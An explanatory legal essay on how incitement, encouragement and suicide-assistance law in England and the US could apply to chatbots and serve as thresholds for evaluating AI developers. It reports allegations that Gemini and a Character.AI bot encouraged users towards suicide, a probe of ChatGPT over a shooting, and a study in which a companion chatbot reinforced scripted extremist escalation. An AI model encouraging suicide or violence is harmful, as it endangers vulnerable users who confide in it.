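# Incitement and encouragement law as a model for judging harmful persuasion by AI systems

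## How criminal law judges words that lead to harm

Incitement and encouragement offences are crimes that a person commits with words, usually by urging someone else to break the law or to end their own life. Many of these offences are complete once the words are communicated, even if nobody acts on them. Courts and legislatures have developed tests over many years for when a speaker should be held responsible. Families, prosecutors and researchers have recently begun using these tests to try to work out how to judge a chatbot that talks a person towards violence or suicide.

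Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. CBS News reports that lawyers for his family have sued Google, alleging that its chatbot Gemini directed him to do it. According to the lawsuit, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Gavalas wrote that he was terrified and scared to die, and Gemini replied, "you are not choosing to die. You are choosing to arrive." These are allegations in a pending case. If a person had typed that reply, what would a prosecutor have to prove?

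### The parts of a crime

Most crimes require both conduct and a particular state of mind, called the fault element, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk of harm). Some also require that the conduct caused a particular result. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives an example of a fault element and an example of a required result. For perjury, the prosecutor must prove that the witness knew or believed the statement was false. Causing death by careless driving requires that the driving caused a death, so a driver who is just as careless but hits nobody has not committed that crime.

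Lawyers call that second kind of crime a result offence. To prove one, the prosecutor must show factual causation (the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct) and legal causation (the conduct is closely enough linked to the harm for the law to hold the defendant responsible). A later free choice by someone else, known as an intervening act, can break the legal link. When someone has died by suicide, the defence can nearly always point to such a choice, so a charge like manslaughter is hard to prove against a speaker.

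Inchoate offences avoid the problem because they are complete when the defendant speaks or sends the words, even if no harm follows. The usual justification is prevention. A police officer need not wait for the full offence before making an arrest, according to an Oxford University Press teaching text. In England the main examples are in the *Serious Crime Act 2007*. Section 44 makes it an offence to do an act capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, intending to encourage or assist it. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Inchoate offences*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, explains that this offence and two related ones replaced the common law crime of incitement in October 2008, and that they apply whether or not anyone goes on to commit the crime.

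Prosecutors do not have to prove that harm occurred, but they generally have to prove more about the defendant's mind. Under section 44, proving that the defendant could foresee that the words would encourage someone is not enough. The related offences require a belief that the crime will happen, and the Crown Prosecution Service tells its lawyers that suspicion is not belief. Attempts, which are also inchoate offences, follow the same pattern. A person can commit criminal damage through recklessness, but is guilty of attempting it only if they intended to damage something.

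Encouraging suicide needs a separate rule because suicide is not a crime in England and section 44 covers only the encouragement of crimes. Section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961 makes it an offence to encourage or assist suicide, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's policy *Suicide* (2010), for acts before February 2010 the prosecution had to prove that the victim had committed or attempted suicide, though it could charge an attempt to assist where the victim had done neither. For acts since then, it must prove only that the suspect did something capable of encouraging or assisting suicide and meant to encourage or assist it. Prosecutors can still charge the result offences of murder and manslaughter. If the jury in such a trial finds that the death was a suicide, it can convict the defendant of the section 2 offence instead.

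An English prosecutor relying on the "choosing to arrive" message would have to prove who wrote it, that it could encourage a suicide, and that the writer meant it to. A jury would probably accept that the wording could do so, and the argument would be about intention. Whether the message affected the man who read it would matter only if the charge were manslaughter.

### From informing to coercing

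Words can push a person towards an act with very different degrees of force, and it helps to rank them by that force. For example, a man is thinking of burgling a former employer who owes him wages, and a friend knows about it.

| Rung | What the friend does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gives facts | Tells him what sentence burglars usually get |
| Advising | Recommends a course | Tells him a burglary would pay better than a lawsuit |
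| Encouraging | Supports him or presses him towards the act | "You've talked about this for weeks. Go tonight." |
| Assisting | Makes the act easier to carry out | Gives him the alarm code |
| Coercing | Overrides his choice with threats or pressure | Threatens to hurt his brother unless he goes |

Cases where someone only informs or plainly coerces cause few disputes. Under the Crown Prosecution Service policy on suicide, someone who only explains the law on assisting suicide commits no offence, while someone who threatens or pressures the victim is clearly covered by the offence. Similarly, a friend who only gives a burglar information leaves the whole decision to the burglar, while a friend who coerces the burglar takes much of that decision away, and a grave enough threat may even give the burglar a defence.

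The middle rungs are harder to judge, and the Minnesota Supreme Court distinguished them most carefully in *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert–Dinkel* (2014). Melchert-Dinkel posed online as a suicidal young nurse and answered posts on suicide websites by Mark Drybrough, 32, of Coventry in England, and Nadia Kajouji, 19, of Ottawa. He feigned sympathy, falsely claimed that he would die too, and urged them to kill themselves, which both did. Minnesota law made it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to intentionally advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide. The trial judge found that he had advised and encouraged the suicides.

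The Supreme Court struck "advise" and "encourage" from the statute and left "assist". It used dictionary definitions, under which "advise" means to inform, "encourage" means to give courage, confidence or hope, and "assist" means to provide what a person needs for the purpose. The judges reasoned that only assisting has a direct causal connection to the death. They also reasoned that a ban on advising and encouraging would cover ordinary conversations in which one person tells another that suicide can be justified, which is an opinion on a matter of public concern. They reversed the convictions and sent the case back to decide whether Melchert-Dinkel had assisted. The Minnesota Court of Appeals (2016) later upheld the narrower ban, along with a jury's verdict against Final Exit Network, a right-to-die organisation.

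The majority held that assistance does not have to be physical and that instructing a particular person in methods can count. A dissenting judge thought this made the word meaningless and wanted proof of some concrete act beyond speech, warning that the majority's reading could extend to books. The majority answered that the statute covers only speech aimed at a specific individual, because it refers to helping "another" and not "others". This distinction matters for chatbots because their replies are nearly always addressed to one person.

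The ranking is still odd, because the court ordered the verbs by what they mean without measuring how the messages affected the two people who read them. A false friend who spends weeks wearing down someone's hesitation may well do more harm than a stranger who supplies a fact, yet in Minnesota the stranger now faces greater legal risk. Harmful persuasion, meaning influence that leads or is liable to lead people to harm themselves or others, happens mostly through encouragement, which the court removed from the criminal law.

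### Why American law punishes less speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution explains that outcome. It bars government from restricting speech because of its content, apart from a few traditional exceptions, and Minnesota's lawyers argued for three of them. The exception for speech integral to a crime did not apply because suicide is not a crime. Incitement, which in US constitutional law means urging unlawful action where the harm is intended, imminent and likely, failed for the same reason. Fraud failed because Melchert-Dinkel's lies had brought him no money or other material advantage. The state therefore had to satisfy strict scrutiny, which allows it to restrict protected speech if it has a compelling interest and the law is drawn narrowly enough to serve it. Saving lives was a compelling interest, but only the ban on assisting suicide was narrow enough.

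English law also protects expression, but as a qualified right that Parliament can limit proportionately, and the English statute still includes the word "encouraging". If Melchert-Dinkel had sent the same messages from England after February 2010, prosecutors could have charged him without proving that he assisted anyone.

A prosecution under section 2 needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, and Crown Prosecution Service policy requires prosecutors to ask whether a case is in the public interest even when the evidence is strong. Factors in favour of prosecuting include a victim under 18 and pressure from the suspect. Factors against include compassion as the sole motive and an effort to talk the victim out of suicide. English law defines the offence broadly and relies on officials to use it sparingly, whereas American courts narrow the offence itself.

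### Criminal and civil liability

The rules described so far apply to criminal cases, in which the state seeks punishment and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the claimant, usually the injured person or their family, seeks compensation or an order telling the defendant to do or stop doing something. The claimant typically has to prove the case only on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. Civil claims can also succeed when the defendant is less to blame. Negligence, the most common civil claim, requires a careless breach of a duty owed to someone and harm resulting from that breach, but the claimant doesn't have to show that the defendant wanted anyone hurt.

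In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, after prosecutors reviewed the suspect's conversations with the chatbot. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), cites Florida law, which treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, as responsible as the perpetrator, provided that someone commits or attempts the crime. "If ChatGPT were a person," Uthmeier said, "it would be facing charges for murder." OpenAI replied that the bot is "not responsible", according to the headline of Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026).

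OpenAI also faces civil suits. Uthmeier filed one on June 1, 2026, which Rinkerman, in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, calls the first such lawsuit by a state. In late September he made a new filing in the same case, seeking to prevent OpenAI development, according to Rohrer (2026) in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. Three suits over the shooting are also in federal court, and OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss them. It argues that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. This argument places ChatGPT on the bottom rung of the ladder, while Uthmeier places it near the top.

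Uthmeier's claim depends heavily on its "if", and he may know it. WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that in September he said he would push for new laws with criminal penalties for companies whose AI aids or abets crimes. He would have less reason to seek new laws if he were confident that the existing offences fitted.

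### What changes when the speaker is a chatbot

The most obvious difficulty is that AI systems have no legal personality, so, as the Law Commission points out, no one can sue or prosecute them. A court has to look for a person or company behind the system and ask what they knew or intended. Any "intention" of the chatbot's own has no legal standing. The same problem arises with coercion. Adam Kunz, a scholar of cults and a former lawyer, told the journalist McHugh (2026), in *When The AI Says To Kill*, that coercion in law requires intent, which he does not think AI can have at present.

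The company behind the system will rarely have intended the harm. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, separates "malicious" interactions, which someone sets up to cause harm, from "dangerous" ones, which are lawful but can still cause unintended harm. It is easy to prosecute a user who has a chatbot write terrorist propaganda, but hard to prosecute a company that lawfully releases a chatbot which then encourages a suicidal user. Panattoni worries about stretching criminal law to cover the company, but also about leaving nobody responsible for serious harms.

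Chatbots also differ from older sources of dangerous words. McHugh compares them with *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that a murderer followed in 1993. The victims' families sued the publisher, which eventually settled. Unlike the book, a chatbot adapts to what the user has just said, including signs of distress. It is also available at night, when friends are asleep, and the conversation is private. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died after long exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot, told a US Senate committee that she learned of some of his last statements only through her lawsuit and had still not been allowed to see his final words (Garcia, 2025).

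AI systems also reach far more people than Melchert-Dinkel, who wrote to people one at a time. The Law Commission reports that ChatGPT was the fifth most visited website in the world by mid-2025, and a pattern in one model's replies can appear in millions of conversations. A criminal trial is designed to examine a single defendant's words to particular listeners. It has no natural way of dealing with a reply that is harmless to almost everyone but disastrous for a few.

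This raises two questions. The first is whether the rules on incitement, encouragement and causation could apply to chatbots and the companies that make them, given that a chatbot has no mind in the legal sense and the company usually wrote none of the words. The second is whether the tests within those rules could serve as thresholds for evaluating AI developers, the companies that train the models, even where no court would convict anyone. A prosecution can fail however dangerous the words were, because the First Amendment protected them, no human being intended them, or the jury could not be sure they made a difference. A developer testing a model before release faces none of those obstacles. It can have the model talk to a simulated user in despair and count how often the model's words are capable of encouraging a suicide, which is the test an English jury would apply to a human speaker.

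## Incitement to violence and the requirement of likely, imminent harm

An English jury can convict a speaker whose words were merely capable of encouraging a crime, if the speaker intended them to encourage it. American incitement law is much narrower. A speaker can legally tell an audience that violence is justified, or even a duty, unless the violence is about to happen and the words are likely to cause it. Judges developed this rule for people addressing crowds, and it fits private conversations poorly.

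### The test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*

The requirement of likely, imminent harm comes from the US Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally at a farm. The film showed twelve hooded figures, some armed, burning a cross. Only the Klansmen and the news crew were there. In his speech the leader said that if the government went on suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken." An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 statute against advocating violence as a means of political reform.

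The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a state may not forbid people to advocate force or lawbreaking unless the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. This test has four elements, and a prosecutor must prove all of them.

The words "directed to" require intent. The speaker must be trying to bring about the lawbreaking, and realising that somebody might take the speech that way isn't enough. Likelihood depends on the audience and the occasion, since a sentence that could start a riot outside a courthouse may have no effect at a dinner party. Imminence means that the lawbreaking must be close at hand, though the Court gave no number of hours or days. The action must also be lawless, and Minnesota could not use this exception against a man who had urged strangers to kill themselves because suicide is not lawless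 action.

The judges never applied these elements to the Klansman. They struck down the Ohio statute because it punished "mere advocacy", so they did not have to decide whether his talk of revenge was likely to lead to actual revenge. They did quote an earlier case that contrasts abstract teaching that violence is right with "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it to such action."

The decision replaced looser tests. In 1927 the Court had let California outlaw advocating violence for political ends simply because it was dangerous to the state. The other main test was "clear and present danger", which Justice William Douglas reviewed in a separate opinion in *Brandenburg*. The Court first used it against people who had handed out pamphlets opposing the draft in the First World War. By 1951 the Court was upholding convictions for what Douglas described as an agreement to teach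 Marxism, and it was asking whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the limit on speech. A risk analyst would weigh a harm in roughly the same way, but this approach can justify limiting speech when the harm is very unlikely, if it is frightening enough. Under the 1969 wording, the state has to show that the harm was likely and imminent, however grave it is.

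### How judges apply the elements

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) depended a good deal on the word "later". In May 1970, a sheriff was clearing antiwar demonstrators off a street at Indiana University when Gregory Hess, standing by the kerb, said loudly, "We'll take the fucking street later," or possibly "again". The Indiana courts convicted him of disorderly conduct, finding that he meant to incite the crowd and was likely to succeed.

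The Supreme Court reversed. Two witnesses had said that Hess wasn't speaking to anyone in particular, so the majority did not think he was advocating any action in the normal sense. At worst, it held, "later" meant lawbreaking "at some indefinite future time". Indiana's judges had also relied on a "tendency to lead to violence", and the majority held that a tendency is not enough. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting with two colleagues, complained that the majority had preferred its own version of events. A man who says that sentence loudly to a crowd, just after the police have pushed it off the road, could well be urging it to go back. Rehnquist's objection has some force, because each element of the test rests on guesses about tone and timing, and judges with the same short set of agreed facts guessed differently.

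*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1982, involved harsher words. Charles Evers, a Mississippi official of the civil rights organisation NAACP, led a boycott of white-owned shops that began in 1966. In April 1969, according to the trial judge, he warned several hundred people that if any of them were found in the "racist stores", "we're gonna break your damn neck." The merchants sued for their lost business and won in the Mississippi courts.

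The justices applied the *Brandenburg* test even though this was a civil case. They reasoned that Evers might be liable for other people's violence if he had authorised, directed or approved particular acts, if his speeches were likely to incite lawbreaking that followed within a reasonable period, or if the speeches were evidence that he had given specific orders elsewhere. The evidence supported none of these grounds. There had been some violence, including shots fired at two houses and a brick through a windscreen. But with one possible exception, the 1966 attacks came weeks or months after Evers's speech that April, and the trial judge found no violence after his 1969 speeches.

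The justices in *Claiborne Hardware* wrote that Evers's liability would have been "a substantial question" if violence had followed his strong language. They were judging imminence partly in hindsight, so a speaker's protection may depend on whether his audience stayed calm. This audience was also fairly hard to intimidate. The trial judge identified four people whose property was attacked because they had ignored the boycott, and all four continued to shop where they liked.

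### Asking for a crime and teaching one

The imminence requirement protects people who argue for lawbreaking in general, but not someone who asks for a particular crime. A man who urges his cousin to burn down a named shop next month commits solicitation, and the delay is no defence. The US Supreme Court explained how solicitation differs from incitement in *United States v. Hansen* (2023).

Helaman Hansen took in nearly $2 million by falsely promising more than 450 noncitizens that they could gain US citizenship through "adult adoption". When one customer's visa was about to expire, Hansen advised him to stay. Prosecutors charged Hansen under a federal law against "encouraging or inducing" illegal immigration, and he argued that the whole provision was invalid because those verbs covered so much innocent speech. The Supreme Court disagreed, 7–2, because it read the verbs in their technical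 sense, as referring to solicitation and facilitation, either of which can be committed with words alone. Solicitation is the intentional encouragement of an unlawful act, and it is complete as soon as the encouragement is given. Facilitation, also called aiding and abetting, is helping a wrongdoer with the intention of furthering the crime, and it requires that someone commit the crime.

Both require an intention to bring about a particular unlawful act. The majority in *Hansen* said that speech with that aim "has no social value" and that the First Amendment does not protect it. Hansen's lawyers had warned that the law would apply to a newspaper columnist who criticises the immigration system and a minister who welcomes undocumented people into a congregation. The majority answered that neither is trying to bring about a specific offence. The requirement of a particular crime therefore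 separates solicitation from merely expressing a view, as the requirements of imminence and likelihood do for incitement.

Detailed instructions can lose constitutional protection even if the reader does not act on them immediately. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) reprints much of the 1997 appeal judgment that allowed relatives of people killed by a reader of *Hit Man* to sue its publisher, Paladin. Paladin conceded that it intended the 130-page manual to train professional murderers, but claimed a constitutional right to publish it. The trial judge accepted that claim, but the appeal court held that a jury could find the steps so thorough that it was "as if the instructor were literally present" at the killing. The book would then count as assistance rather than advocacy, so it would not matter how long the reader waited before using it.

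The judges tried to keep the ruling narrow. They thought the First Amendment might well rule out liability where a publisher merely knows, or could foresee, that a reader might misuse the information. Broadcasters feared lawsuits over copycat crimes, and the judges answered that someone who imitates a murder in a film is misusing the film, whereas Perry, the killer in this case, used *Hit Man* as its publisher intended. The ruling therefore depended heavily on Paladin's concession, and it is hard to imagine an AI company making a similar one. A chatbot that gives the same steps to a user who asks for them is closer to the manual in what it provides, but closer to the film in intent.

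### Two broader standards

The UK's offence of encouraging terrorism, in section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006*, has no imminence requirement. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Explanation of offence* (2026) sets out its elements. The defendant must publish a statement to members of the public. A reasonable person must be likely to understand the statement as encouraging some of them, directly or indirectly, to commit, prepare or instigate terrorism. The defendant must also intend that encouragement or be reckless about it. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

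Unlike in *Brandenburg*, "likely" here refers to how people would understand the words, so a prosecutor need not show that violence was probable or that anyone felt encouraged. Indirect encouragement includes glorifying terrorism in a way that invites people to copy it now. The Independent Reviewer's example is someone who posts a picture of the man who murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and calls him a "hero". A defendant accused only of recklessness has a defence if he can show that the statement clearly did not express his own views or have his endorsement, although no reported case has involved that defence. The Ohio Klansman, who invited a television crew to film him, would have faced much greater legal risk in Britain.

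The government has since asked Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, to look at the offence again. His *Terms of Reference* (2026) cover the evidence prosecutors need and how the offence "can and should operate in the online environment."

A different model comes from the United Nations. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit the advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action*, which the UN human rights office drew up after a series of expert workshops, offers six factors for deciding when speech is bad enough to be a crime:

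- the social and political context
- the speaker's position, including standing with the audience
- intent
- the content and form of the words
- the extent of the speech, including its reach
- the likelihood of harm, including how imminent it is

Each factor is a matter of degree, but a statement must satisfy every one to count as criminal, according to Faith4Rights (2022), a summary of the test. UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center calls this "a high threshold". The plan's intent requirement is stricter than that of the British offence. According to Media Defence's *Hate Speech*, a training module, the plan requires advocacy and incitement, and merely circulating material does not qualify. Recklessness would not be enough. The plan is broader than *Brandenburg* mainly because it covers discrimination and hostility as well as violence.

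### One message in three settings

Suppose the message is "The migrants in that hostel will leave only if someone drives them out by force. Stop waiting for other people to do it." A man shouts it at night to an angry crowd outside the hostel gate. An author prints it in a political book. A chatbot repeats it privately, in varying words, to the same lonely user for months. The table is based on the assumptions that the man at the gate means what he says and that the chatbot's words count as speech, although the second is disputed.

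| Rule | Crowd at the gate | Book | Chatbot over months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US incitement | All elements present | Fails on imminence | Fails on intent, and on imminence until the user is about to act |
| US solicitation | All elements present | Probably fails on intent to bring about this attack | Fails on intent |
| US aiding by instruction | Fails: no instructions | Fails: no instructions | Fails unless the chatbot also explains how |
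| UK encouragement of terrorism | All elements present | Recklessness is enough | Probably fails on audience |
| Rabat Plan | Probably satisfies all six | Fails on likelihood | Fails on intent and reach |

Judges designed the American incitement test for the easy case of a speaker urging on a crowd. The speaker can see both the people and the building he wants them to attack.

American and British law treat the book differently. A reader may not act until months after buying it, if ever, so a US prosecutor could not show that violence was imminent. Solicitation is arguable because the passage names a target, but the author could say that he wanted readers to agree with him and had no particular attack in mind, which would often be hard to disprove. The same defence would fail in Britain if he knew that some readers might take the passage as encouragement and published it without a good reason.

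The British offence is the widest of the five in most respects, but it probably does not cover the chatbot's private campaign, because each reply goes to one person and not to the public. A prosecutor might argue that a chatbot open to any subscriber resembles a meeting open to anyone who pays, which the law treats as public, but only one user takes part in each conversation. A British prosecutor would do better with the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, which applies without a public audience, though it requires a person with a guilty mind.

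American incitement law can also miss persuasion that builds up over months. Suppose that on the last night the user writes that he is standing outside the hostel and asks whether to go in, and the chatbot tells him to. That message could satisfy both likelihood and imminence. The earlier months would matter only as background, although they may have done most to persuade him. "Steeling" a person for violence, a phrase the *Brandenburg* judges borrowed, seems a fair description of those months, but the messages from any single day might not meet the test.

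Intent is missing throughout, and it is a separate problem whether the state of mind of someone at the company could meet that requirement. If a human friend had sent these messages and meant them, the law of solicitation would cover the case, and the months involved would not be a defence.

### Time to answer back

The usual argument for the imminence rule is that time lets other people reply. Lawyers often trace this argument to Justice Louis Brandeis's opinion in the 1927 California case, which the Supreme Court cited in *Claiborne Hardware*. If a speaker calls for violence next year, opponents can answer him, the police can prepare, and listeners can calm down and think. If the violence is seconds away, nobody has time to answer, and punishing the speaker may be the only remedy left. On this view, the rule protects listeners as well as speakers, because it treats listeners as people who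 can hear a bad argument and reject it.

Something like this happened in Mississippi in 1969. Evers spoke on April 19 and again on April 21. On April 20, Aaron Henry, who led the NAACP in the state, came to town and urged moderation before a large gathering, so Evers's listeners heard both men.

A chatbot user has plenty of time to reflect, but nobody else is in the conversation to argue against the chatbot. His family and friends can't answer messages they haven't seen. If he takes his doubts back to the same chatbot, his reflection becomes part of the conversation that worried him. In this case, the imminence rule counts months of delay in the speaker's favour, when the delay may only have given the speaker longer to persuade him.

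There is little evidence on how often a chatbot would encourage a user who is moving towards violence. *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* describes a test of one companion platform, Ourdream AI, in September 2025. The researcher played seven kinds of would-be extremist and took each through five stages, from airing a grievance to stating an intention to commit violence. About 28 per cent of the conversations reached full escalation. Another 31 per cent de-escalated early, and the chatbot steadily resisted the characters with far-right or incel views (incels are men who blame women for their lack of a partner).

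These figures are limited because the study ran each combination of ideology and companion personality only three times and counted a reply as reinforcement if the companion acknowledged the escalation without challenging it. The users were scripted, so the test measured how often the platform's companions went along with escalation and could not show that anyone would have been persuaded. The results still complicate the idea that a private chat contains no counter-speech, because the chatbot, the only party able to argue back, sometimes did.

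Private pressure is also much older than chatbots. A cult leader can isolate a follower, and a friend can write letters that nobody else reads. The imminence requirement excludes much of this pressure, and American law leaves this gap open partly because solicitation law covers the worst cases. A legislature could close it by dropping the requirement for repeated, private urging of a single person.

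The reply is that such a rule would reach ordinary political speech. It would cover two exiles who spend a year texting each other that a dictator must be overthrown by force. Judging by the history Douglas recounted in *Brandenburg*, it would soon reach well beyond private chats. Under the older tests, the government jailed opponents of the First World War for speeches and pamphlets whose danger he thought "puny". In Britain, where the standard is looser, one defendant in the UK Supreme Court case *R v ABJ (Appellant); R v BDN (Appellant)* is charged with expressing support for Hamas in a speech in Brighton on October 8, 2023, while reckless about whether listeners would be encouraged to support it. The appeal was heard before any trial. This is a related offence, and many people will think the prosecution justified, but the charge concerns a political speech and does not depend on imminent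 violence.

Fiction is an even harder case. A novelist might use a chatbot to write a thriller in which a recruiter talks a young man into an attack, and the recruiter's lines could match, word for word, the ones that the lonely user received. Eugene Volokh, a constitutional scholar, told McHugh that restrictions on chatbots "will interfere with legitimate people wanting to use this" technology, and asked who would decide which speech is likely to turn into violence.

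The imminence requirement can also be defended without assuming that anyone will answer the speaker. The judges in the *Hit Man* case remarked that the Supreme Court had explained its *Brandenburg* rule very little. They offered their own reason, reprinted by Gillman and colleagues, that people are not free if they cannot attack the law in the most passionate terms. This reason applies equally in private, where people often say what they would never say to a crowd.

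The reply seems right as an objection to relaxing the imminence requirement in general. It has less force against a narrow rule that covers only intentionally urging a real person to commit a particular crime, but the law of solicitation already covers that. Dropping the requirement would therefore do little about the chatbot at the hostel, because the case against it fails for lack of a guilty mind, however urgent the messages were. A developer deciding what its model may output has less reason to wait until violence is imminent, because its decision doesn't send anyone to prison, but it must still distinguish the novelist from the man at the gate.

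## Encouraging suicide, self-harm or crime when no harm need follow

Three English statutes let prosecutors charge someone for words that encourage suicide, serious self-harm or crime, even if the harm was not imminent or never happened. The main limit on these offences is that the prosecutor must prove what the speaker intended or believed, which is difficult when the speaker is a chatbot.

### Three statutes with a common pattern

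Parliament stopped treating suicide as a crime in 1961 but kept an offence for other people involved. The original wording, in *Suicide Act 1961, Section 2*, punished anyone who "aids, abets, counsels or procures" a suicide or an attempt at one. Because those verbs describe accomplices to an act, prosecutors had to prove that a suicide or an attempt had taken place. *Encouraging or assisting suicide (England and Wales)*, a 2009 amendment, removed that requirement by replacing the verbs with the present test of an act "capable of encouraging or assisting" suicide. Under *Criminal liability for complicity in another's suicide*, someone who posts a message on an open forum can commit the offence without having any particular reader in mind.

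Sections 44 to 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 apply the same idea to crimes. Suppose three people encourage or help a burglar. His brother texts "Go tonight" because he wants the burglary to happen, and commits the section 44 offence. A shopkeeper who doesn't care either way sells him a crowbar, believing that he will break into a house and that the crowbar will help, and commits the section 45 offence. A driver gives him a lift, believing that he is about to commit either a burglary or a robbery but not knowing which, and commits the section 46 offence. The maximum sentence is generally the one for the crime itself, so encouraging a murder can bring life imprisonment. Defendants have a defence if they can show that they acted reasonably.

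Self-harm, like suicide, is not a crime, so encouraging it needed its own offence. The Law Commission had recommended an offence modelled on the one for suicide. The government explained in *Crackdown on those who assist in self-harm*, a press release from May 2025, that section 184 of the Online Safety Act 2023 carried out only part of that recommendation. That section covers messages and publications, but not handing someone something to hurt themselves with. Sections 135 and 136 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replace it with an offence that people can commit by any means.

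| Offence | What the defendant encourages or assists | Fault element | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide Act 1961, section 2 | Suicide or an attempt | Intention to encourage or assist | 14 years |
| Serious Crime Act 2007, section 44 | A crime | Intention to encourage or assist | Generally that of the crime |
| Serious Crime Act 2007, section 45 | A crime | Belief that it will happen and that the act will encourage or assist it | Generally that of the crime |
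| Serious Crime Act 2007, section 46 | One of several possible crimes | Belief that at least one will happen and that the act will encourage or assist it | Generally that of the crime |
| Online Safety Act 2023, section 184 | Serious self-harm, through communications only | Intention to encourage or assist | 5 years |
| Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 135 | Serious self-harm, by any means | Intention to encourage or assist | 5 years |

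The last of these does not appear to be in force yet. The official text of the 2026 Act, as of late August, labels both new sections "prospective". *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 255* leaves the starting date to ministers, and to Northern Ireland's Department of Justice for that part of the UK. In *MOJ circular*, Powell reported on November 9, 2026 that four other sections of the Act were in force, but did not list these two. Section 136 also repeals section 184, so the 2023 offence remains the law until ministers bring the new one into force.

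### The parts of the self-harm offence

Under section 135, a prosecutor must first prove an act "capable of encouraging or assisting" serious self-harm. The Act doesn't define "capable", but in ordinary English it means the words could have encouraged someone, so the prosecutor doesn't have to show that they did or probably would have. Encouragement includes pressuring a person, with or without threats.

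This is a low bar, and *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 136* lowers it further by judging the act on the facts as the defendant believed them to be. Suppose a man goads someone he believes is a desperate teenager to self-harm, but the person is really a police officer. His messages could not make the officer self-harm, but he still commits the offence if they could have encouraged the teenager he imagined. *Suicide Act 1961, Section 2A* contains the same rule.

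The prosecutor must also prove that the defendant intended to encourage or assist serious self-harm. This makes the offence narrower than the British offence of encouraging terrorism, for which recklessness is enough. A woman who writes a frank account of her own self-harm, knowing that some readers might copy her, commits no offence unless she intends to encourage them.

The harm she has in mind must be serious, which the Act defines as grievous bodily harm. English courts take that to mean really serious injury, so urging someone to inflict a minor injury falls outside the offence. Section 184 expressly includes a series of smaller injuries that together amount to grievous bodily harm. The new section has no such clause, though a court might well read it the same way. The question could matter a good deal to someone who is pressed to injure themselves a little more each day.

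As with encouraging suicide, the defendant need not have a specific person in mind, and nobody has to be hurt. Section 136 also provides that an internet provider does not commit the offence merely by carrying someone else's message.

The new offence excludes conduct consisting only of omissions. A man who reads a despairing message from a friend and doesn't reply has not encouraged anything. On the same reasoning, a chatbot's failure to suggest a helpline would not count, although a developer would probably want to test for it early on. The English offences can help a developer identify replies that make things worse, but not failures to offer help that might have worked.

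### The case of Tyler Webb

Prosecutors first charged someone under section 184 in July 2024. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Prison term for 'legal first' prosecution*, Tyler Webb, then 22, had met a woman of the same age in an online mental health forum. On the messaging app Telegram, he repeatedly told her to hurt herself, and then to kill herself during a video call so that he could watch. She injured herself after one request and lost consciousness during a later call. On July 2 he spent much of a 44-minute call pressing her to make another attempt. When it became clear that she would not, he said he would block her, and she went to the police.

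Webb pleaded guilty in May 2025 to encouraging suicide and encouraging serious self-harm. The court sentenced him to nine years and four months, to begin in hospital because of his mental health difficulties. Eight years and two months of that were for encouraging a suicide that did not happen.

The prosecution did not need to prove any injury, but the injuries made Webb's intention much easier to prove. The first time they spoke, the woman hurt herself at his request, which showed he knew she would act on what he told her. He then watched her try to end her life and urged her to try again, so, as the Crown Prosecution Service put it, he "could not claim he was fantasising or in role play." She had also recorded one of the calls. If she had ignored his first message and blocked him, he could have been just as guilty, but prosecutors would have had to prove his intention from a single vicious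 message.

Other convictions have followed. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Teenager associated with online sextortion network jailed under Online Safety Act* reports that Elijah Palmer, 18, was jailed for four years and nine months for several offences, including encouraging a young victim to self-harm. Webb and Palmer both persistently targeted individuals, so their cases show that the offence works against deliberate cruelty. They don't show how a jury would treat a careless post or a clumsy attempt at sympathy.

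### Whom the intention requirement protects

Charities that support people who self-harm feared that the new offence might cover their advice. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records that Lord Addington raised this in the House of Lords in March, proposing an amendment that would require official guidance to distinguish the crime from supportive or therapeutic work. He accepted that the government did not intend to prosecute charities, but suggested that it could happen by mistake.

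Baroness Levitt, replying for the government, pointed to two safeguards: the defendant must intend to encourage or assist serious self-harm, and the act must be capable of doing so. She said ministers knew of no case involving therapeutic support in which prosecutors had struggled to decide whether to charge. She added that the Crown Prosecution Service would update its guidance for the wider offence. Addington withdrew his amendment.

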